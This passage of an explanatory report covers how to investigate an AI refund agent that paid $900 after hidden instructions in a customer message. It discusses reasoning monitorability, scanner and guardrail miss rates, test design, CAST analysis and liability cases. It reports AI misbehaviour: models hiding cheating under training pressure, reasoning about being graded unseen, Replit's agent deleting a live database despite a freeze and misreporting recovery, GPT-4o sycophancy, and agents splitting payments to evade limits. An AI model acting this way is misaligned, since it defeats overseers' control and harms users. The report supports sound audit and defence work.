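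Astra is also much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. An attacker could hide similar instructions in a customer's message, and might then influence the reasoning trace as well as the refund.

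### Why investigators should still read the reasoning

A reasoning trace can contain evidence that investigators would not find anywhere else. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote down a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. An investigator who had only the code might not have been able to tell a deliberate plan from a mistake.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far worse when they saw only actions and final outputs than when they saw the reasoning. Even with Astra, monitors generally performed much better with access to the reasoning.

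*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, argues that for most practical purposes a reasoning trace needs to be monitorable, and nobody has to establish that it is faithful. Monitorability is how well a reader can use the trace to detect a particular behaviour. The argument is convincing for a live monitor, which only has to flag suspicious runs for someone to check. But an investigator has to explain a particular payment to people who may dispute the explanation, and a trace that helps raise an alarm may still give the wrong reason for the payment.

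But a possible reason can help investigators decide what to test. Suppose the model's reasoning includes the fact that the customer has ordered from the company for ten years, which investigators may not have considered as a cause. They can remove that fact from the order record, resample, and see whether the refund rate changes. If it doesn't, they have ruled out one explanation with little effort.

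Reading a trace correctly can also be difficult. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of possible security flaws. The jury had the code, the correct answer, and each model's reasoning and final answer. It graded one model's analyses correctly 42% of the time, when always choosing the most common grade would have been correct 53% of the time. Across three models, it marked only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, the jury accepted a technical-sounding account of a memory error that two human reviewers rejected as impossible.

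How much a trace adds also depends on who reads it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites research in which the usefulness of summaries and traces for predicting correct answers varied substantially with how strong the reader was and whether the reader could see the prompt. An investigator should therefore read the refund agent's reasoning alongside its full context and not rely solely on another model's opinion of that reasoning.

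### How training can make the reasoning less informative

Suppose a developer lowers a model's score in training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Ezell and colleagues cite 2025 research by Baker and colleagues in which strong pressure of this kind led models to hide their bad behaviour.

The industry has largely accepted this concern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises AI companies to avoid training reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker restated OpenAI's commitment not to apply direct pressure to the reasoning of its leading models. They also found that models had too little control over their reasoning to pose a major risk to monitoring, but Astra's results have since made that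 finding out of date.

OpenAI found that Astra's greater control over its written reasoning went along with a greater ability to act or answer without it. OpenAI does not attribute the increase in control to direct pressure or changes to the model's architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, doubts that rising ability explains the whole decline in monitorability. It points to Astra's limited use of "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. It also suggests that Anthropic may have accidentally trained Claude models on their reasoning text, which could explain why they had more control over it than earlier OpenAI models had over theirs.

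An investigator should ask the provider whether any stage of training graded the reasoning text and, if so, on what criteria. If training penalised mentions of following suspicious instructions, the absence of such mentions from the refund agent's reasoning would be much weaker evidence.

### What an investigator can obtain

What the company can read depends on the model it chose and on settings from before the incident.

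| Model | Full reasoning | Readable summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | No display setting returns it | Only if the developer turned it on | Yes |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Not available through the programming interface | Only if the developer requested it | Yes, by default when OpenAI does not store the response |
| Gemini | Google returns summaries instead | Sometimes empty | Yes |
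| gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable family | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that the encrypted signature is always present, even when the summary is empty. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop the reasoning from the context after the model's final answer. A company that uses gpt-oss should therefore log the reasoning before dropping it.

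In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for reasoning in the session logs of Anthropic's programming tool and finding a 600-character encrypted signature but no readable text. McCanna writes that getting the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement. A company without one would have to depend on Anthropic's cooperation or a legal order.

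The company should keep the encrypted copy anyway. Anthropic's servers decrypt this copy when a customer sends it back in a later request, so Anthropic should be able to recover the text even if it has no log. An outside investigator cannot count on continuing the conversation from another account with the reasoning intact, because OpenAI removes reasoning that came from another organisation, and some of the newest Claude models accept it only from the original account or a linked one.

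These controls also limit experiments. An investigator might want to delete the hidden text from the customer's message but keep the agent's original reasoning, to see whether the reasoning alone leads to a refund. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops the reasoning if someone edits the text before it. The newest Claude models also check for such edits and may reject the request. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in an ordinary answer may not work either, since several recent Claude models can refuse to do so.

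### What interpretability can add

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal values represent. A provider can recompute those values from the recorded tokens and look for influences that the model never wrote down. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while it carried them out. Anthropic also found that the model did not always put its reasoning about being graded into words.

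Li and colleagues show why such findings need care. They fed 200 of DeepSeek-14B's own security analyses back through the model and trained simple classifiers (probes) on its internal values. The probes detected whether an analysis included steps such as identifying a flaw, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. But a classifier given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected the content of the text fed to the model rather than what had led to its answer.

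The researchers then neutralised the internal pattern linked to identifying a flaw while the model generated new analyses. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised random patterns. Two sets of runs without interference produced identical text, so ordinary variation did not cause the changes. This is some evidence that the pattern influenced the verdict, though the result was borderline (*p* = 0.051).

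In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted hints that appeared to come from an authority. They tried seven kinds of analysis but found no compact mechanism behind the changed answers. The mechanism may have been spread across the model, or the methods may have missed a compact one.

If the provider examined the refund run this way, it might find that a pattern associated with obeying instructions appeared just before the refund call. That would be a good lead, especially if the written reasoning did not mention the hidden text. To show that the payment depended on the pattern, the provider would have to alter it and generate new runs, which again measures the agent's tendency. The company would also need an independent check of the result, because only the provider has the weights.

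### How to use these accounts in the refund case

Investigators can rely on an account for different things depending on when and how someone or something produced it.

| Account | What it can support alone | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, from a reliable log | The model wrote these words before the payment | The stated reason caused the payment; factors it does not mention had no effect |
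| Provider's summary | An explanation is worth testing | The reasoning's exact content, order and certainty |
| Explanation given afterwards | An explanation is worth testing | Everything it asserts about the incident |

None of these accounts can establish a fact about the outside world. In 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent wrongly told a user that deleted data could not be recovered.

The refund company has only the encrypted reasoning, so it should ask the provider for the full text. If the reasoning quotes the hidden instructions and gives them as the reason for the refund, it supports the evidence from the reruns, in which the agent paid 12 times in 100 with the hidden instructions and never without them. If the reasoning mentions only a damaged item, the reruns are still evidence that the hidden instructions led to the refund, and investigators should test the damage claim as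 a possible second cause.

The company can also ask the agent why it paid, as long as it labels the answer as written after the incident and saves the question with it. If either the reasoning or the later answer contains "a manager approved this", the investigator should check the approvals system. The system's complete log for that day has no matching entry, so the sentence would be evidence that the agent made a false statement.

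## Auditing tests, guardrails and permissions

The company can establish what would have stopped the payment even if it can't determine why the agent made it. An investigator can load the version of the refund tool from the day of the incident, disconnect it from the payment processor and send it a request for $900 with no approval number. The tool accepts the request. After the investigator adds a few lines of code to block unapproved refunds above $200, the tool rejects the same request.

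In the style of Halpern's equations, the payment with the limit in place is

payment = min(request, permitted)

Here *request* is 1 if the agent asks for the refund and 0 otherwise. *Permitted* is 1 only if the amount is at most $200 or a person has approved it. For an unapproved $900 refund, *permitted* is 0, so the payment is 0 whatever the model outputs. The hidden text, the sampling and the server load can affect only *request*. Two tests of the tool are enough to show whether the limit would have blocked the payment, whereas estimating the effect of the hidden text took hundreds of reruns.

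This finding is exact, but it covers only a single request for $900. After a refusal, the agent might ask for approval, or it might send five refunds of $180, each below the limit. Splitting the refund is a realistic worry, since Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping in most of the cases Anthropic reported in October 2026. A limit on the total refunded per order would block the smaller payments too, provided the agent had no other way to give money away, such as issuing gift cards. If the limit applied only to each request, investigators would have to rerun the agent with the altered tool and count how often it split the refund.

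The limit also needs testing on edge cases. An investigator might try $200.00 and $200.01, a reused approval number, and two simultaneous requests. If the tool checks both requests before it records either, two $150 refunds could both go through despite a $200 limit on the order.

### Which cases the company tested

An investigator will also want to know why nobody noticed the missing limit before launch. For each unusual situation the agent might face, they can ask whether the company could have foreseen it, whether anyone tested it, on which version and with what result, and who accepted the remaining risk.

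MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* suggests starting with the people a system could hurt and working out how to monitor for each kind of harm, which does not require understanding the system's inner workings. For the refund agent, the list would include honest customers whose refunds it wrongly refuses as well as the company that loses money to fraud. The investigator can then compare the list with the test records, which might look like this:

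| Situation | Reason to foresee it | Test record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund below $200 | It is most of the agent's work | 2,900 tests on prompt version 11, no failures |
| Customer openly asks for $900 | The company wrote a rule for it | 100 tests on prompt version 11; the agent asked for approval every time |
| Message with hidden instructions | Published attacks on other agents, such as EchoLeak | None |
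| Approvals system offline | Two outages in the past year | None |

The refund happened on version 14 of the prompt, so the tests the company did run were on an earlier system. The results probably still apply if versions 12 to 14 changed only the greeting, but they may not if someone shortened the approval rule to save tokens. Ojewale and colleagues recommend versioning prompts, tool definitions and safety policies, and recording who changed each one and when. They also recommend recording the limitations people knew about when they signed off a release.

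Suppose the head of customer service signed off on the launch by email because "3,000 tests passed and the refund limit is in place". The email shows who accepted the risk and suggests that this person misunderstood what the limit was. It does not mention hidden instructions, so the investigator would ask whether anyone had raised them.

### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose the agent fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

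1. (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. To get the limit down to one in a million by testing alone, the company would need three million clean tests. (For 100 clean runs the rule gives 3%, slightly less than the 3.7% from the Wilson interval used for the reruns, which applies a stricter standard at the upper end.)

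All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one real message in 1,000 contains hidden instructions like these, and the agent then pays 12% of the time, as it did in the reruns. That would cause about 120 bad refunds in a million messages, or $108,000 at $900 each. Yet a random sample of 3,000 real messages would have about a 70% chance of producing no bad refunds.

A much smaller test would do better if every message in it contained the hidden text. Twenty-five such messages would produce at least one bad refund about 96% of the time. Fraudsters also change the mix of messages once they discover that a trick works, so a sample of last month's traffic may not represent next month's.

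### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) answers most of an auditor's questions about testing. The failure was foreseeable, since OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. But no evaluation in the launch process measured it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt"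 slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user results, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial shared a weakness with the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI acknowledges can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also looks at those ratings in its user trials, so a model with a stronger tendency to please people could be expected to do well in them. Good results in both training and the trial were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed.

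An auditor should also ask what would have happened if each test had gone badly, including whether the result could have stopped the launch. OpenAI says that certain safety evaluations could block a release, but that it had used evaluations of problems such as hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It has since committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

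OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in making the model sycophantic when combined. But it states without qualification that it had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. Anyone with the list of launch tests could have confirmed that before the release, without knowing anything about the training. OpenAI does not name who made the final decision, which an outside investigator would want to know.

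### Did the guardrail run on this call?

Suppose the refund company had also installed a scanner for hidden instructions. Any finding in the last column could explain why the scanner did not stop the payment, and each would require a different fix.

| Question | Where to look | A finding that could explain the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Did the scanner exist? | Code and purchase records | The company bought it but never connected it |
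| Was it switched on? | Configuration on the day | It was set to log warnings, not to block |
| Did it run on this call? | The scanner's log, matched by run number | It checked the order record but not the customer's message |
| What did it return? | The logged score and threshold | The message scored 0.38, and the threshold was 0.5 |
| How often does it miss? | Tests on messages like the company's | It misses a third of hidden instructions |

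Investigators can easily overlook whether the scanner ran. Many scanners check the text that an agent's tools return, such as web pages and database records, while a customer's message may reach the model by another route. If the scanner did run, replaying it is simple. Many scanners are small classifiers that score each text without sampling tokens, so the same version should give the saved message almost exactly the same score again.

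It is harder to establish how often a scanner misses hidden instructions, because published scores can be misleading. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen scanners on two sets of agent tasks and an older set of emails, tables and code. At thresholds that kept false alarms to 1%, one scanner, PIGuard, caught 95% of the hidden instructions in the older set but only 2% in one of the agent sets. Its training data included more than 1,100 complete examples from the older set. The scanner that did best on both agent sets caught 82% and 100% of the instructions in them, but 38% in the older set. Liu used fixed attacks, so an attack tailored to a particular scanner would probably evade it more often.

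False alarms often explain why a guardrail was off or set too leniently. The scanner PIGuard gave the harmless tool message "Password updated." its maximum danger score. Another scanner, at its default setting, flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs in one set of tasks, enough to interrupt 69% of the tasks. If staff had switched off a scanner like that, an investigator should look at its false alarms before concluding that the staff were careless.

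Guardrail models that look for unsafe content have similar trade-offs. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them and listed PolyGuard-8B among those with low error rates on users' prompts. PolyGuard-8B still missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. The guardrails performed worse on prompts that attackers had encoded, for example with a simple cipher. The refund company would have to test its scanner on its own kinds of messages, including ones with hidden text.

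### Two guardrails can miss the same attack

A company might add a second scanner to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if the second scanner misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, both miss 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. Out of 10,000 attacks, that is 300 missed instead of 25.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on agents' proposed actions miss the same ones. The test set had 560 actions that a guardrail should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, so the second judge missed about half of what the first had missed. A layer of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% alone, but combined with one of the judges it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their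 errors were independent.

One possible reason is that AI judges have similar weaknesses, but some of the overlap may only reflect cases that are hard for any judge. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar, older result from John Knight and Nancy Leveson. They found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the hard parts. The paper also cites a study of programs written by twelve AI models, in which a majority vote of five improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent.

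A guardrail's accuracy alone does not show how much it adds to the other guardrails. When Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, the layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting an escalation to a human as a miss. But the stack as a whole caught no more dangerous actions, because each one the extra rules caught had already been caught by at least one of the three judges beside the rule layer. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions on its own, but it caught a few that three judges had let through. So an investigator should run the recorded attack, and variations on it, through all of a company's guardrails together.

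The fixed rules have limits too. Their developers had worked with many of the same test cases, and the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked in a set from areas they did not target. Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the rules. But the company needs only a simple rule about the amount and the approval to guard against the $900 refund, and that rule applies however someone words the hidden text.

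Auditors also need to check the guardrail's version. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider ran a different version of one judge than Yang expected, and in 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field recording which model had answered. An auditor who tests an AI guardrail months after an incident could easily be testing a different model.

### What the agent had permission to do

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent changes to live systems. The agent later told Lemkin that it had panicked and ignored instructions to wait for human approval.

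That confession is weak evidence about what happened inside the model. The permissions are much better documented, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which live users depend on. Masad wrote that this "should never be possible". Evidently the freeze, like the refund company's approval rule, was only an instruction, and no technical control stopped the agent from writing to the database.

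Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. Tom's Hardware quoted Masad as saying the change would "prevent this categorically". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation, then in beta, as a way to test changes without endangering live data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, although for most apps it can read an up-to-date copy.

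An auditor could verify that the agent is blocked from changing production data by giving it a test project and trying to change a harmless production record with the agent's own credentials. The auditor should also check which database an app uses. According to the documentation, an app can connect to an outside database instead of Replit's own, and the block may not extend to it.

In the refund case, the investigator would list everything the agent's credentials allowed it to do, not just what the company intended. Access to any tool the task did not need would be what Ezell and colleagues call excessive access. Perhaps the agent only needed to look up orders and propose refunds, and a separate service with its own credentials could have paid them. The investigator would also ask who granted the access and whether anyone had reviewed it since.

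### Whether human approval was a real check

If a supervisor had reviewed the $900 refund, they might have approved it anyway. Approval is a meaningful check only if the approver has enough time and information to judge the request and the power to refuse it.

Work records can show how much time approvers had. A supervisor who handles 600 requests in an eight-hour shift has at most 48 seconds for each. The company can also reconstruct what approvers saw on the screen from the software version in use that day. If the supervisor saw only "Refund of $900, customer reports damaged item" in the agent's own words, they could not have seen the hidden text or the lack of evidence for the damage.

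To judge whether supervisors had the power to refuse requests, the investigator could look at what happened after past refusals. If supervisors had to justify refusals but not approvals, or if their bonuses depended on fast replies, they had a reason not to refuse. A supervisor who approved 4,000 requests and refused none may have received only sound requests, or may not have been reading them. The company could test this by mixing in requests that a careful supervisor should refuse.

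Replit's current process for publishing database changes gives the approver more information. It flags changes that could delete data and offers a test on a copy of the production database, then waits for approval before changing the real one. Users still have to understand what they are approving, because renaming a column deletes its data if they don't confirm that the change is a rename.

People may also make the same mistakes as the system they supervise. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) examines an algorithm that selected patients for extra medical care. It automatically enrolled those with the highest risk scores and referred many others for evaluation. Black patients in the programme were sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that the algorithm was underestimating their needs. The doctors were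 not a dependable safeguard, because they trusted the model and had a similar bias.

This also affects how investigators count a guardrail's successes. An escalation to a human is a catch only if somebody reads the request and stops the action. One of the AI judges in Yang's tests escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and five of the paper's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted those escalations as catches or misses.

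### Applying CAST to the refund case

The audits so far have produced a list of faults but have not explained how they came to exist together. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for this called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). It treats safety as a problem of control, in which people, rules and machines keep a system within safe limits, and asks why the controls did not work. It does not look for a single root cause. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)* summarises the five steps in Leveson's handbook. Applied to the refund case, with some invented details, they would go roughly as follows:

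1. **Assemble the basic facts.** The loss is $900. The hazard is that the agent can pay large refunds without approval, and the safety constraint is that nobody, human or AI, may do so. The timeline supplies the events.
2. **Map the control structure.** Managers set the refund rules, engineers build them into the software, and the software controls the agent. Information should flow back up through payment reports and complaints.
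3. **Examine each part.** For every person or component with some control over refunds, find out what it was responsible for, how it contributed to the loss, and why.
4. **Look for flaws in the structure as a whole.** These include poor communication, missing feedback, commercial pressure and changes that nobody reassessed.
5. **Recommend changes.** Give each one an owner, and arrange to check later whether it worked.

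For the third step, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* also includes asking what each person believed about the system and what circumstances they were working in.

| Who | Responsibility | Contribution to the loss | Why it made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service manager | Set the refund rules | Asked for a $200 limit without specifying that software should enforce it | Human staff had always followed the written rule |
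| Payments engineers | Build a reliable refund tool | Let the tool accept any amount | They had built it for supervisors, who could approve large refunds themselves |
| Agent developers | Keep the agent within company rules | Put the limit only in the prompt | The agent had asked for approval in all 100 tests of large refunds |
| Finance team | Detect improper payments | Did not compare refunds with approvals | Large refunds without approval had been very rare |

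The analysis should also cover the agent, but investigators don't need to guess what it believed. They can record the instructions and information in its context, the $900 payment call, and how often it repeated the payment in reruns.

The fourth step reveals problems that don't appear in any single row. Each group assumed another was enforcing the limit. The tool was designed for supervisors, and its design became unsafe only when the company gave it to an agent. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the old tool was safe for its new user to use. There was also no feedback. A weekly list of refunds above $200 with no matching approval would have exposed the problem without anyone studying the model.

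For the fifth step, the company could have the payments engineers add a limit per order and ask finance to produce the weekly list. It could also require a review whenever an agent receives access to a tool designed for people. To check the first repair every month, someone outside the engineering team could submit an unapproved $900 request to a test copy.

Walsh and Schulker found a similar pattern in the hospital case without needing to explain any individual score. The engineers had trained the algorithm to predict future insurance claims as a stand-in for medical need, but some groups of patients used less care than they needed. Administrators approved the algorithm without understanding how it worked, and neither they, the doctors nor the engineers received information about its performance in use. The recommendations included predicting a better measure of health, such as the number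 of active chronic conditions, and publishing anonymised results.

CAST does not estimate how much each factor contributed, and another analyst could reasonably draw the control structure differently. The method also has no obvious stopping point. In a worked example about a chemical plant, Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* extends the analysis from the plant manager to the parent company, and then to the fire brigade, the city government and the local residents. A company investigating a $900 refund would presumably stop well before reaching the city government.

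### Hindsight bias

After the loss, a limit in the refund tool looks obvious. *Engineering a Safer World* warns that phrases such as "should have" in an accident report nearly always come from hindsight bias, because someone who knows the outcome can always identify a better decision. The test of the tool is open to this misuse as well. It proves that a limit would have blocked the payment, but not that anyone had good reason to add one at the time. (Whether the company had a legal duty to do so is a separate matter.)

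A partial remedy is to judge decisions only by records from before the incident, and to read all of those records instead of searching for the one warning that came true. If the company listed three risks before launch and hidden instructions came first, ignoring that risk is hard to defend. If hidden instructions were number 47 of 60, with no sign that they were more urgent than the rest, it is more useful to ask how the company ranked its risks.

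The 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, shows what investigators can miss if they stop at the last mistake. The pilots took off from a runway that was too short without checking that their compass heading matched the correct runway. MIT OpenCourseWare's analysis records that construction had changed the route to the runway, so their airport chart was wrong. The airport had faxed the airline a notice of the change, but the airline did not include it in the crew's flight papers. It was dark, and the two runways looked very similar from where the aircraft stood. Retraining pilots to check their heading would not have corrected the chart or delivered the notice.

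### Compliance on paper

A company's systems can also be unsafe when its documents are impeccable. Lexington's airport had fully complied with requirements in its last three federal inspections, and its managers believed that following the official guidelines was enough to make it safe. The chemical plant in Leveson's example passed several safety inspections a year, which helped convince city officials that it was harmless, yet it restarted a unit while some of its safety equipment was not working.

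The refund company could show an inspector a policy requiring approval above $200, a prompt containing the same rule and a report of 3,000 successful tests, all genuine, even though its refund tool does not enforce the limit. The inspector could discover this in a few seconds by sending the tool a $900 request. Similarly, an audit of approvals should start from a sample of large payments and look for the approval behind each one, because payments made without approval would not appear in the approvals file.

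### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave better when its context suggests that it is being tested. Test messages can contain clues, such as customers called "John Test", orders with no history or unusually tidy spelling. The model's output may not show that it has detected them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did some of its reasoning about being graded without writing it down.

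This would undermine the rule of three, which assumes that the agent fails as often in tests as in use. Suppose the agent recognised 90% of the 3,000 tests and behaved perfectly in those because it recognised them. Only the other 300 would show how it normally behaves, though in practice nobody would know which ones they were. The upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses.

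Investigators can reduce the problem by building tests from real messages and order records, with personal details replaced by realistic invented ones, and connecting the agent to a copy of the refund tool that responds like the real one. They can also compare how the agent behaves in tests with how it behaves in real use. If it asks for approval on every large refund in tests but on only 95% of similar refunds in the company's logs, the tests are probably too easy or too recognisable as tests.

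None of this affects the test of the limit itself, because the investigator sends the $900 request straight to the tool and no model is involved that could recognise the test.

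## From findings to responsible parties

The investigators in the refund case know that hidden text reached the agent, that it probably led to the refund, and that a limit in the refund tool would have blocked the payment. They still have to work out who is responsible. That could mean who caused the payment, who was at fault, who has to bear the loss or who owes an explanation, and these may be different people.

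### Four kinds of responsibility

The hidden text, the agent's decision and the missing limit all helped to cause the payment. Fault is narrower than causation because it applies only to people or organisations that fell short of a standard they could have met, given what they knew or should have known.

Legal liability means having to pay compensation, return money or stop doing something, and it does not always require fault. Suppose the customer had copied the message from an online complaint template without noticing the hidden text. The customer would have done nothing wrong but would probably still have to return the $900, because many legal systems require people to give back money they received by mistake.

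An organisation can also owe an explanation when it is neither at fault nor liable. For example, the model's provider may owe one even if it did nothing wrong, because only the provider can decrypt the agent's reasoning.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in 1968 with a story about a sea captain who got drunk and lost his ship. The captain says the winter storms were responsible, while the court holds the captain responsible. Both uses of "responsible" are correct, because storms can cause a shipwreck but can't be held legally responsible for it. The refund agent is responsible only in the way the storms were. It helped cause the payment, but it has no money to pay compensation and no legal duties to break.

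Halpern's equations for causes also give each cause a degree of responsibility, but he defines blame separately. A person's degree of blame is their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they considered possible. In Halpern's example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and none of the ten knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

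Suppose that when the payments engineers built the refund tool, they saw a 1% chance that an AI agent would use it with no other check on the amount. The missing limit would be decisive in that case, so their degree of blame is 0.01 × 1, or 0.01. If they later learned about the agent and saw a 50% chance of an unchecked payment, their blame for leaving the tool unchanged would be 0.5. The weakness of this measure is that a team that never thought about the risk scores zero. A court would also ask what a competent team would have thought about.

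### Who could have prevented the refund

The table sets out what each party in the refund case controlled, what it knew and what it could have done.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have known | How it could have prevented the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training | Models sometimes obey hidden instructions | Train the model to resist them better, with no guarantee of success |
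| The company, as deployer | The prompt, the scaffolding, the agent's permissions and the tests | Its own $200 rule, and published attacks such as EchoLeak | Test the agent with hidden text, or give it no power to pay |
| Payments engineers, as tool makers | The refund tool's code | Supervisors would use the tool; perhaps not that an agent would | Add the limit |
| Head of customer service, who approved the launch | Whether the agent went live | The test results, which did not cover hidden instructions | Ask what enforced the limit |
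| Supervisor, who approves large refunds | Only the requests that arrived for approval | Nothing about this refund | Nothing, because the agent never asked |
| Whoever wrote the hidden text | The text | What the text was for | Not write it |

The supervisor is the easiest party to clear of responsibility. Company policy named supervisors as the safeguard, but this supervisor never received the request and so had no chance to refuse it.

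Whoever wrote the hidden text is the most clearly at fault, if the purpose was to get money dishonestly. To recover the $900 on that basis, the company would have to show who wrote the text and that it led to the payment. The reruns put a lower bound on the probability of necessity, so they would help show that the text led to the payment, but they would not help identify who wrote it.

An attacker's guilt does not excuse the company. The company had the cheapest way to stop the payment, a few lines of code that it could have added without understanding the model. The provider's best measure was more expensive and less certain, and the provider could not have known that the company's refund tool lacked a limit. On these facts, the company would have more reason to blame itself than the provider. That could change if the provider had advertised the model as safe against hidden instructions,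 or if an outside firm had sold the refund tool with a promise that it enforced limits.

Because the company lost its own money, contracts would probably settle most of this. Courts get involved more often when an AI system harms an outsider, for example by promising a customer a refund that the company then refuses to pay.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. This was wrong, and the correct rule was on a page the chatbot linked to. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and exchanged emails with the airline for months. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not pay.

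Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

To establish negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. A screenshot proved what the chatbot had written, and the airline's webpage proved that it was wrong. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full price. The tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot produced that answer, and Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked.

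Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal considered the chatbot part of the airline's website.

The tribunal's reasoning is thinnest on the element of negligence. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but the decision describes no evidence about how the chatbot was built or tested. In practice, the wrong answer and the airline's failure to justify it were enough to support the finding. An airline that had produced a thorough test record might have done better.

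Missing records also weakened Air Canada's case on other points. It relied on its contract terms without supplying them, so that defence failed. It did not provide the bereavement fare either, so the tribunal drew an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline. It therefore accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 per flight. A company that loses its AI agent's logs could be treated the same way.

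### Newer rulings in Germany and China

*Moffatt* is a small claims decision and does not bind other courts. But in May 2026, a higher court in Germany directly considered whether a company can escape liability because nobody can explain its chatbot's output.

Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments by two doctors known on German television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes, although neither had that qualification. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued for an injunction and has published the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm.

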